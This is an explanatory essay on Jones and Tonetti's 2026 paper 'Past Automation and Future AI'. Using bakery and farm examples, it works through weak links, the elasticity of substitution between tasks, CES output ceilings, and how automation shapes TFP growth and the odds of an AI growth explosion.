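# Jones and Tonetti's "Past Automation and Future AI": Would Weak Links Slow an AI Growth Explosion?

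## What does the paper claim, and what terms does a reader need?

Economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence will speed up economic growth. Some expect a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would barely be visible in national statistics. Others take seriously the possibility of a *growth explosion*, in which growth keeps accelerating. In the extreme case, modeled income becomes infinite at a finite date. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) reach a conclusion between these two views. They estimate how automation has worked in the United States since 1950, fit a mathematical model to that record, and use the model to project future growth.

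Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation, meaning machines taking over work that people used to do, and what that history implies for the coming decades of AI. They find that most of it did, because machines improve much faster than people do, so an economy gains by handing more of its work to machines. For the coming decades, they find that growth accelerates, but slowly, because output is still limited by the work that people do.

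Jones and Tonetti's main result is that weak links delay an AI growth explosion, though one remains possible. Their draft of 29 March 2026 has two main scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve the way the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

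### Authors, drafts and a disclosure

Jones and Tonetti are economists at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit, issued their paper as working paper 36050 on 23 November 2026. NBER working papers circulate for comment before peer review, and this one had already been circulating for most of the year.

The paper's figures have changed between versions, so they mean little without a date. Jones and Tonetti warn on the cover of version 0.3, dated 15 January, that the numbers will change, and on version 0.4, dated 29 March, that they may change. In January they put output in 2060 at 19% above the path it would follow without any acceleration; in March the figure for their slower scenario was 13%. A summer revision followed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a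 talk by Jones, describes a fastest scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, compared with close to 10% in the fastest March scenario. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks, and in January they called this the key "weak link" in their results.

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, makes the same case for general readers of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and discloses in an author's note that he now works for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. 冷眸 (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, translates the note into Chinese. Anthropic contacted Jones about joining when the essay was already in proofs, and since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid Anthropic employee. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's announcement, *Stanford economist Charles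 Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, confirms the leave without dating it and names his new workplace as the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. Such jobs bring academics better pay and potentially stock options, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, so he has a real financial interest. But the slow acceleration was already the main finding of the January draft, more than five months before Jones started the job. The job could only have influenced later revisions, and the November issue came out almost five months after he started.

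### The vocabulary, in a bakery

A *task* is one of the steps needed to produce something. In a bakery, the tasks include mixing dough, baking, serving customers and doing the accounts. *Capital* is the ovens, the premises and the software in the till, and *labor* is the hours that people work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either one can perform a given task, and a task is automated when capital becomes the cheaper way to do it. The list of tasks never grows, because new technology only adds new ways of doing existing tasks. For example, tilling soil by hand, with an ox and a plow, or with a satellite-guided tractor is the same task.

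If machines do 80 of the bakery's 100 tasks, the *automated share*, written β, is 0.8. The *automation rate*, x, counts only what people still do. At 2% a year, machines take over 2% of the remaining 20 tasks, which is less than half a task. (Both numbers are close to the March draft's estimates for American private business.)

A *weak link* is an essential task whose low output limits total output, however well the other tasks are done. For example, if a bakery's only oven is already full, a second dough mixer won't increase the amount of bread it makes.

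How much a weak link limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high σ, since a small price change makes many shoppers switch. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3 in the March draft, so when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 3% more of it relative to the rest. Bayesian Investor gives 0.2 for the summer revision, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited dough cannot raise output beyond what the oven allows. When σ is 1 or above, an endless supply of one task could raise output without limit.

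This σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Within a task, the model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes, so a machine that can do the accounts replaces the bookkeeper completely. Jones and Tonetti can therefore have machines replace people in task after task and still find that the remaining human work limits total output.

*Factor shares* are the fractions of income that go to labor and to capital. If the bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and electricity, and spends $65,000 of it on wages, the labor share is 65% and the capital share is 35%. These are also the average shares for US private business from 1950 to 2023 in the March draft.

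Economists use those shares to calculate growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in capital and labor doesn't account for. Suppose the bakery uses 3% more capital and 1% more labor one year, and its output rises 3%. Weighted by their shares, the extra inputs account for 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.7 percentage points of that rise. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, from better recipes, a better kitchen layout, or any other change not counted as capital or labor.

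Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave at Princeton in February, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. In the paper's March draft, stopping the spread of automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later TFP growth in private business. TFP growth is only part of economic growth, which probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.

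*Calibration* means choosing the numbers inside a model so that it reproduces measured facts. Jones and Tonetti choose theirs so that the model comes as close as possible to, among other things, the US capital share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. A calibrated model's forecasts are trustworthy only near the conditions it was fitted to, and AI may push the economy into conditions that nobody has measured.

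The *idea production function* is the equation for how research spending and existing knowledge create new ideas. For the bakery, it describes how trial batches and existing recipes lead to new recipes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can take over research tasks too, so growth can lead to further growth.

### What a growth rate does to income

In the translated essay, Jones suggests that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, and that in some cases standard growth models produce rates above 10%. Compounded over time, these rates would lead to far higher incomes than the familiar 2%, as a starting income of $50,000 shows.

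| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $67,000 | $91,000 | 35 |
| 5% | $104,000 | $216,000 | 14 |
| 10% | $209,000 | $872,000 | 7 |

The last column uses the rule of 70, which gives the approximate doubling time as 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. Income growing at 10% a year rises more than seventeenfold in 30 years. The same increase takes about 145 years at 2%, so 30 years of 10% growth would multiply income by roughly as much as all the growth since 1880.

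In the strict sense, a growth explosion means that income becomes infinite by a finite date. Constant growth, even at 10%, keeps income finite at every date, so an explosion requires the doubling time to shrink. If income first doubles in 35 years, then in 17.5, then in 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years, and the formula gives infinite income in year 70. By then the equations must have stopped describing a real economy, because something they omit, such as land or energy, has become scarce.

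### Where the idea of weak links comes from

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after record cold at launch made its O-rings, which are small rubber seals, brittle enough to leak. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes Jones's account of how the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring theory" of economic development. Kremer multiplied together the quality of work at each step of production. If ten steps are each done at 99%, the result has about 90% of its full value. If one of the ten drops to 50%, the total falls to about 46%, and extra care at the other nine can recover little of the loss. In 2011 Jones used such weak links to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. For example, a bad electricity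 supply hurts every firm that needs electricity.

A second, older root is what economists now call the cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many player-hours to perform today as it did in Beethoven's time, yet musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore grow expensive compared with factory goods. As spending shifts toward activities that improve slowly, the growth of the whole economy depends more on them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI, suggesting that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also showed that fully automating both production and research could still set off a growth explosion, so the tension in the new paper was already present in 2019.

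The paper's formal framework comes from task models. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, firms replace workers with machines task by task, the way mechanical looms replaced weavers and electronic computers later replaced the people whose job title was "computer". In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added an opposing force, the creation of new tasks at which people have the advantage. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out. They point out that when every task is essential, adding one can easily lower output, because one more task can hold back production. Leaving new tasks out simplifies the model a good deal, but it also removes one way people have found new work after past waves of automation.

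Most of this earlier literature showed what automation could do in theory. Jones and Tonetti mainly contribute measurement. They use industry data to estimate how much automation has actually done, then use those estimates to constrain the forecast.

### The problem of the steady 2%

Any forecast of explosive growth has to account for the fact that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with a deep dip in the Great Depression and a rebound around the Second World War, but no lasting change of pace. Thomas Edison was only beginning his experiments with electric light in the 1870s, and engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all came later. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research, according to Jones, whom Conversable Economist quotes, but none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the clearest example.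 Income growth has stayed at about 2% a year even though transistor density has doubled about every two years since the 1960s and a desktop machine now has around 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s.

Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to further automation. Some version of this loop has run for 150 years without a growth explosion. The usual argument for an explosion relies on the same loop, so anyone who predicts one now has to explain what AI changes.

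Part of the answer may be that ideas get harder to find, as Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued in 2020. Each great technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, and growth would have slowed without the next one. AI could be the next such technology, transforming daily life but only keeping growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen.

Weak links are a complementary explanation. Past inventions made some tasks vastly more productive but barely changed others, and these weak links held back total output. On this account, growth takes off only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which, as Jones puts it, "delays the large gains".

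The steady 2% growth rate is strong evidence against a sudden takeoff but much weaker evidence against an eventual one. The data cover a single country and begin after the Industrial Revolution had already raised growth well above its earlier level, so lasting accelerations have happened before. Jones also notes, in 冷眸's translation, that earlier machines replaced physical work and a few narrow mental tasks, which made human intelligence more valuable. A machine that could do any mental task would make human intelligence less valuable, an effect that the data since 1870 do not measure.

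## Why can a few slow tasks hold back the whole economy?

Whether weak links can keep growth near 2% depends on how the outputs of different tasks combine into total output. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, Jones and Tonetti use the formula

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists call this a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ stays the same however much of each task the economy does. The full model has a continuum of tasks, gives each one a weight for its importance, and multiplies the result by a term for other sources of productivity. But two tasks are enough to see why output has a ceiling.

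### A bakery with unlimited dough

The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where all the exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Suppose a bakery's two tasks are mixing and baking, and each starts with an output of 200 units. Then Y = 1/(0.005 + 0.005) = 100. If the output of mixing rises tenfold, its term shrinks from 0.005 to 0.0005 and Y rises to 182. If the output of mixing becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, but baking's term is still 0.005, so Y rises only to 200. Whenever σ is below 1, progress in one task can at most remove that task's term from the sum.

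The height of the ceiling depends on σ. In the table below, the bakery always starts with an output of 100 and equal spending on the two tasks, and only the output of mixing changes.

| Output of mixing | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 125 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| 10 times | 134 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 100 times | 135 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Infinite | 135 | 200 | infinite | infinite |

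At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of mixing raises total output by most of what infinite mixing would. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in mixing multiplies total output by about 3.2, though with no mixing there would still be no bread. At σ = 2 the bakery would keep a quarter of its output with no mixing, which is reasonable for two rival products but strange for two steps in making the same loaf.

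### What infinite software would be worth

A real economy has too many tasks to list their outputs, and most of those outputs have no common unit. Jones and Tonetti instead use cost shares, which economists can estimate from national accounts. Let s be the share of all costs that currently goes to the tasks AI will make infinitely productive.

In a competitive economy, firms pay for each group of tasks according to what a little more of it would add to output. With a CES function, this means that a group's cost share equals its term as a fraction of the whole sum inside the brackets. If we scale that sum to 1, the tasks that AI will transform contribute s and all the others contribute 1 − s. Infinite productivity deletes the s, which leaves 1 − s. Raising this to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), gives new output as a multiple of old output:

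New output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

We can check the formula against the bakery, where mixing accounts for half of the costs. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives 2 to the power of 1, so output doubles from 100 to 200.

When the cost share s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, the gain is about equal to s. Jones uses this rule in slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, where he tells alumni that software is 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. At the σ of 0.3 in the March draft, the gain is less than half of that.

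Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third.

| σ | Exponent σ/(1−σ) | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 11% |
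| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6.2% | 238% |

Infinite productivity in cognitive tasks, which make up a third of the economy, would raise output by only 19.0% at σ = 0.3 (the March draft gives 18%, but 19.0% is the exact answer). This is a one-time rise in the level of output, equal to about nine years of growth at 2%.

The result hardly depends on assuming that software is infinite. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of software tasks would raise GDP by 0.7%, most of the 0.9% that infinite software would bring. As a task becomes abundant, it becomes cheap and its share of costs shrinks, so further improvement adds less and less to GDP.

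The cost shares matter more, and both are rough. The 2% for software is based on an industry category that accounted for less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021. That category includes software companies and other publishers, but leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and other employers. Still, doubling the share to 4% would raise the gain at σ = 0.3 to only 1.8%, so the conclusion about software is fairly safe. The one-third share for cognitive work is an assumption. If it were half of GDP, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 35%.

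### Where do the freed workers go?

Jones and Tonetti derive the formula "assuming no other changes", meaning the remaining tasks produce exactly as much as before. But if machines do all cognitive work at practically no cost, the people who used to do it are free to do something else, and the formula leaves out whatever they then produce.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends that time understanding clients' objectives and testing strategies. If document review used to take a third of the lawyer's hours, the other work now gets 50% more time.

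The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Suppose the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks and are as useful there as the inputs already in place. The remaining tasks' share of all inputs rises from 1 − s to 1, so their output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying the formula by this factor raises its exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, the gain from infinite cognitive work rises from 19% to 78%, and the gain from infinite software rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

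These larger gains come from extending the formula and are not Jones and Tonetti's own figures, but the exponent appears elsewhere in their March draft. When they measure past automation, they note that as machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them, which makes labor more productive. If people are equally good at every task, this effect is exactly (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)), where β is the automated share. In their framework, firms also choose how to spread capital and labor across tasks, so the problem is mainly with the formula as an illustration and much less with the growth simulations.

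The 78% gain depends on a generous assumption, however, that former office workers would be as useful as the inputs already in *all* the remaining tasks, including those that machines do. If they can move only into the remaining human tasks, such as nursing or electrical work, and the machines stay where they are, the number of people in those tasks doubles and the gain at σ = 0.3 is 48%.

| σ | Freed workers add nothing | Freed workers join the remaining human tasks | Freed inputs spread over all remaining tasks |
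|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 30% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% | 406% |

*Gain in total output from infinitely productive cognitive work, with s = 1/3.*

Even the 48% figure depends on a redundant accountant being able to wire a house as well as an electrician can. Many couldn't without years of retraining, so the immediate gain would be closer to the first column. Over time, people retrain, new workers choose different careers, and firms build more machines for whatever is still scarce, so the gain moves toward the last column.

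Spread over ten years, a 19% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, which would make for a very good decade. A 78% gain would add about 6 points, making growth faster than any in modern American peacetime history.

Moving people and machines between tasks matters most when σ is low. As σ approaches zero, the gain in the first column disappears, but the gain in the last column falls only to 50%, because 50% more inputs can still do 50% more work. A low σ therefore rules out large gains only if people and machines can't move between tasks.

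The same problem affects another example in Jones's slides, where making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have "modest effects". If all 20 links cost the same and σ is 0.3, the formula gives 2.3 times the original output, even if no inputs move between links. If the freed inputs move to the other three links and are equally useful there, output rises fifteenfold. Both gains are finite, but neither is modest.

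Time to adjust matters just as much when a task fails. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports from Jones and Tonetti's recent work that if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become a tenth as productive, output falls by 68% "on impact". The production function gives the same 68% at σ = 0.2 if every input stays where it is. If people and machines could move to the failing tasks until the economy was balanced again, output would fall by only about 6%.

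Workers often can't move to a failing task in time to help. According to Neely, a newly installed router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data in November 2026, causing a nationwide ground stop. Airlines couldn't have fixed this by reassigning baggage handlers. Over several years, though, an economy can add spare capacity to almost any task that keeps failing.

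### The evidence for a low σ

Everything so far depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume rather than estimate. They support their choice of 0.3 with research on a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. This elasticity measures how much firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines.

Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which argues for a mean estimate of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025. All these estimates are below 1.

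Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper bound on σ. Suppose bakers' wages rise. As long as machines do the mixing and people do the serving, the bakery can only adjust the proportions of the two tasks a little, and σ describes how much. Given time, it can also buy a self-service till and hand a human task to a machine. Data on wages, workers and machines reflect both responses, so the elasticity between capital and labor should be larger than σ, the elasticity between tasks.

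The argument is sound within the model, but its usefulness depends on what the estimates measured. If a study covers a period too short for much automation, the second response is missing and the estimate is close to σ itself. Young's range would then imply a gain from infinite cognitive work of 31% to 50%, instead of 19%, if no workers move. An upper bound also doesn't show how far below it σ is, and Oberfield and Raval's highest figure would allow a σ of 0.7 and a gain of 158%.

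It is also unclear whether a single σ can describe the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti write that they typically think of their framework as describing one sector, such as agriculture or motor vehicles. Within a car factory, a low σ is plausible because extra engines don't make up for missing wheels. But they also apply the framework to private business as a whole, where σ partly depends on what people choose to buy. If AI made entertainment nearly free and plumbing stayed expensive, people could watch more films and put off a new bathroom.

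Baumol's cost disease suggests that switching away from slowly improving services is limited, because spending has shifted toward them. So σ is probably below 1 across sectors too, but we can't tell from this whether it is 0.3 or 0.8.

σ is likely to be higher over long periods because people eventually redesign the process to avoid a bottleneck. Email, for example, made stamping and sorting letters unnecessary rather than automating those steps. Jones and Tonetti would describe this as a new procedure for an old task, delivering a message, and count it as higher productivity in that task. That is consistent, but it makes σ depend on how finely we divide up the work. A list of tasks that includes "sort the letters" needs a higher σ than one that only includes "deliver the message", because the economy managed with far less sorting.

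Other elasticities can change over time. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model firms that adopt computer vision (AI that interprets images). Each use has a fixed cost, such as training the system, so automation pays first where a firm can spread that cost over a lot of work. In their projection, the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above 1 to below 1 as the technology spreads. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti, who also expect machines and people to substitute for each other more easily than tasks do. But it makes applying an elasticity from one stage of automation to another risky.

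### Computers' shrinking share of income

The other evidence in the March draft comes from computers. Jones points out that our productivity hasn't grown in proportion to the enormous growth in computing power, because computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were above 1, cheaper computing should have led firms to use so much more of it that computers earned a growing share of income. If σ were 1, the share would have stayed constant. In US private business, the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti say this is exactly what we would expect if σ were below 1.

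The direction of the change supports them, but its size is puzzling. If computers had kept doing the same tasks since 2000 while the output of those tasks grew tenfold relative to the economy, then at σ = 0.3 computers' share of income should have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.02%, but it actually fell by less than a third.

In the model, computers also took over new tasks, which raised their share and offset most of the fall. This is plausible, since firms now use computers for navigation, payments, advertising and much else that people or older machines used to do. But once we allow for new tasks, we can no longer infer σ from the fall in the share. A σ of 0.9 would produce the same fall with no new tasks if the output of computer tasks had grown about 25-fold relative to the economy. So the computer data are decent evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3.

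The fall could also have other causes. The peak came at the height of an investment boom, and measured from the 3.7% before the peak, the fall is about half as large. Some computing has moved into cars, tractors and factory equipment, where statisticians may count it as part of the machine. Most firms own their computers instead of renting them, so nobody observes the income a computer generates. Statisticians have to estimate it from purchase prices, depreciation and rates of return, and a change in any of these can change the share even if σ is 1. The figures come from data published in 2024, so they don't include the recent surge in spending on AI data centers.

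### Why did σ fall from 0.3 to 0.2?

Bayesian Investor reports that the summer revision changed σ to 0.2, but does not explain why. Jones and Tonetti probably kept that value, because the 68% loss Neely reported in late November fits a σ of 0.2. A σ of 0.3 would give a loss of 39%.

Jones and Tonetti may have chosen a σ of 0.2 because of their own upper-bound argument. If the average elasticity between capital and labor is 0.3, and σ must be lower than that, then 0.3 is the highest value they could defend from the meta-analysis, and 0.2 is a more natural choice. High values of σ also produce awkward historical results. At 0.5, for example, the March draft attributes more than 100% of private-business TFP growth to automation.

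Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in the paper almost entirely to the low σ rather than the rate of automation, but also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The second claim is too strong. If machines did every task, the slowest-improving machines would still hold back the rest, and σ would determine by how much. The ceiling on output would rise much faster, though, if even the slowest machines improved faster than people do.

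If nobody changes tasks, lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the gain from infinite cognitive work from 19% to 11%. If all the freed people and machines find equally useful work, the gain falls from 78% to 66%. In this example, how easily they can move to the remaining tasks matters much more than whether σ is 0.2 or 0.3.

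## How does automation raise productivity in the model?

Real machines have finite productivity, which improves by a few percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms compare costs for each task to decide whether a machine has become cheap enough to use. This comparison implies, oddly, that when automation is gradual, productivity doesn't change at the moment a machine takes over a task.

### When does a machine take over?

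Suppose a farmhand earns $100 a day and tills a quarter of an acre in that time with a hoe, so tilling by hand costs $400 an acre. A machine rents for $600 a day and tills one acre in that time. It is four times as fast as the farmhand but costs six times as much per day, so the farm hires people.

Now let the machine improve by 3.5% a year, while the wage, the rent and the farmhand's speed stay the same.

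| Year | Machine tills per day | Cost per acre by machine | Cost per acre by hand | Who tills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 acre | $600 | $400 | People |
| 12 | 1.5 acres | $400 | $400 | Either |
| 32 | 3 acres | $200 | $400 | Machine |
| 52 | 6 acres | $100 | $400 | Machine |

In general, a firm uses capital for a task whenever

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

where ψₖ is how much of the task one unit of capital can do, ψₗ is how much one unit of labor can do, r is the rental price of capital and w is the wage. Each side is the amount of the task that a dollar buys. The task switches when the two sides are equal.

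Rising wages can also make automation worthwhile, even if machines don't improve. If the farmhand's wage rose to $150 a day, tilling by hand would cost $600 an acre and the original machine would break even. The automated share β therefore depends on prices as well as technology.

Jones and Tonetti assume that once a task is automated, it stays automated. They consider this plausible because their data points are about a decade apart. Exceptions do occur. In Britain in the 2000s, when cheap labor was easy to find, hand car washes displaced many automatic ones. But such cases are rare enough that the assumption probably does little harm.

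### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Suppose the farm has 150 acres to till. In year 12, tilling them by hand takes 600 days of work at $100 a day, or $60,000. The machine takes 100 days at $600 a day, which is also $60,000. If the farm switches, it replaces $60,000 of labor with $60,000 of capital and tills the same land, so TFP stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti prove this for the whole economy. In their accounts, the direct effect of automation on TFP growth is

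β̇/(1−σ) × (cost with labor − cost with capital)

where β̇ is the yearly increase in the automated share, and the two costs are those of the tasks now switching, measured relative to total output. Firms switch exactly when the costs are equal, so the bracket is zero however many tasks switch.

The proof requires wages, rents and productivities to change smoothly. If a three-acre machine had replaced the one-acre machine overnight, the cost of tilling would have dropped from $400 to $200 an acre. If tilling made up 1% of the economy's costs, TFP would have jumped by about 0.5%. Tractors improved slowly enough that the assumption is reasonable for them. It is riskier for AI, because a new model may suddenly do many tasks for much less than people charge.

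Jones and Tonetti therefore give "zero!" as one answer to how much growth comes from automation, but they add that it depends on the definition. They compare the question to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms account for nearly all growth if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year.

The same ambiguity affects case studies of automation. If researchers compared our farm in year 32 with a neighbor still using hoes, they would find that automation had halved the cost of tilling. They would be correct, but the whole saving comes from improvements to the machine after the switch. The March draft's estimate that automation accounts for 87% of TFP growth in private business also includes improvements made to machines after they replace labor.

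### The gain comes afterwards

Without the automation term, TFP growth is just the average improvement in how well machines and people do their own tasks, weighted by their shares of income, plus growth from other sources. Jones and Tonetti rearrange this into their key equation:

TFP growth = Ẑ + ψ̂ₗ + s_K × (ψ̂ₖ − ψ̂ₗ)

A hat means a growth rate. Ẑ is growth from other sources, such as better quality or a better allocation of resources between firms. ψ̂ₗ is how fast people improve at the tasks they do, ψ̂ₖ is how fast machines improve at theirs, and s_K is the capital share. In words:

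**TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)**

Suppose people improve by 0.5% a year, machines improve by 3.5%, other sources contribute nothing, and the capital share is 40%. TFP then grows by 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7% a year. It would grow by 0.5% if people did everything and by 3.5% if machines did. The 3-point gap between machines and people is the smallest that Jones and Tonetti report for any sector in their March version. The smallest gap was 5 points in their January draft, which used a higher σ.

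The capital share is the right weight because it measures the share of the economy's spending that goes to tasks done by machines. When σ is below 1, this share shrinks as machines improve. Suppose the cost of machine tasks relative to human tasks falls to a quarter of its old level. If σ is 0.3, firms increase their use of machine tasks relative to human tasks by only about 52%, so relative spending on machine tasks falls by 62%. If no further tasks switched from people to machines, the capital share would fall from 40% to about 20%, and TFP growth from 1.7% to 1.1%.

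Automation counteracts this decline by moving tasks from the group improving by 0.5% a year to the group improving by 3.5%, which keeps the capital share up. But Markus' Academy notes that TFP growth can slow even while automation advances, because people still do the tasks that improve slowly.

### Why does capital seem to be getting worse?

Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, but it also spreads machines over more. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 people and 100 machines. If people do 50 of the tasks and machines do the other 50, each task has two people or two machines. If machines then take over 10 more tasks and the number of machines stays the same, each human task has 2.5 people, but each automated task has 1.67 machines. Jones and Tonetti call the effect on machines "capital depletion".

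Economists often summarize production with two productivity terms. *Labor-augmenting productivity*, A, multiplies labor, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. *Capital-augmenting productivity*, B, does the same for capital. If machines are equally good at all the tasks they do, and people at all of theirs, then

A = Z × ψₗ × (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

B = Z × ψₖ × (1/β)^(1/(1−σ))

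so a higher automated share raises A and lowers B. In the example, β rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At σ = 0.3, this raises A by 38% and lowers B by 23%, even though no person or machine has become any better or worse at any task.

The task model helps with an old puzzle about whether a faster computer is like owning two slow ones, a rise in B, or like giving its user more hours in the day, a rise in A. Many economists have chosen B and used the falling price of computers to measure its growth. In the task model, a faster computer raises ψₖ on the tasks that computers already do. It doesn't make an accountant better at calming an anxious client, but the accountant's work may still become more valuable because it is combined with faster calculation.

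Jones and Tonetti calculate A from output per unit of labor, with an adjustment for changes in the labor share. B is then whatever makes the two terms add up to measured TFP growth. For private business from 1950 to 2023, the March draft gives

1.2 = 0.35 × (−1.0) + 0.65 × 2.3

(The rounded numbers on the right add up to 1.1, but the unrounded data give 1.2.) Jones and Tonetti's January slides, which use a σ of 0.5, have −1.2 and 2.4 instead.

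A decline of 1.0% a year over 73 years means that B has roughly halved. B can fall because machines spread over more tasks, even if the machines themselves don't get worse. If B measured only the quality of machines, a unit of capital would be half as useful today as it was in 1950, which is hard to believe given that computers have replaced adding machines.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If those tasks had used an average amount of labor, concentration would have raised A by 1.7/(1−0.3) = 2.4 points a year. The switch itself adds nothing to TFP, so capital depletion must cancel this gain when both are weighted by income shares. Depletion would therefore have lowered B by 2.4 × 0.65/0.35 = 4.5 points a year.

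| Percentage points per year | Labor (A) | Capital (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured growth | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| Effect of tasks moving to machines | 2.4 | −4.5 |
| Improvement within tasks, plus other sources | −0.1 | 3.5 |

On these numbers, machines improved quickly while people hardly improved at all, although the measured growth rates of A and B suggest the opposite. The bottom row depends heavily on the 1.7% figure, which came from ChatGPT.

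The fall in B is evidence for the model, but it isn't conclusive. Alwyn Young found the same pattern in US data in 2025 using a different measure of output, so it is unlikely to be just a result of Jones and Tonetti's method. But the pattern could have other explanations. Statisticians count part of the improvement in computers as extra capital, and if they overstate that improvement, capital appears to grow faster than it does and B more slowly. A decline in Z would also lower B.

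B also doesn't fall in every sector. The January slides cite its decline in four of six sectors as evidence that σ is below 1 and automation is rising. In March, with σ at 0.3, B's growth rate in motor vehicles changed from −0.8% to 0.1%, so B fell in three of the six. B can also rise in the model, because machines may improve faster than they spread, so the sign of its growth is a weak test.

### What Benjamin Jones and Liu had already shown

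The twist in favor of labor and against capital comes from Aghion and colleagues. Their 2019 model holds the productivity of machines and people at each task constant, so machines can't improve after they take over a task. If automation raises TFP in that model, it must do so when the machine takes over, because the machine was already cheaper.

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of that chapter, and Xiaojie Liu changed this in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). They let machines improve, and by different amounts on different tasks. Better machines lower the capital share by making automated tasks cheap, while wider automation raises it by giving machines more tasks. If these effects balance, the economy can grow at a steady rate with a stable capital share, even though people still do many tasks.

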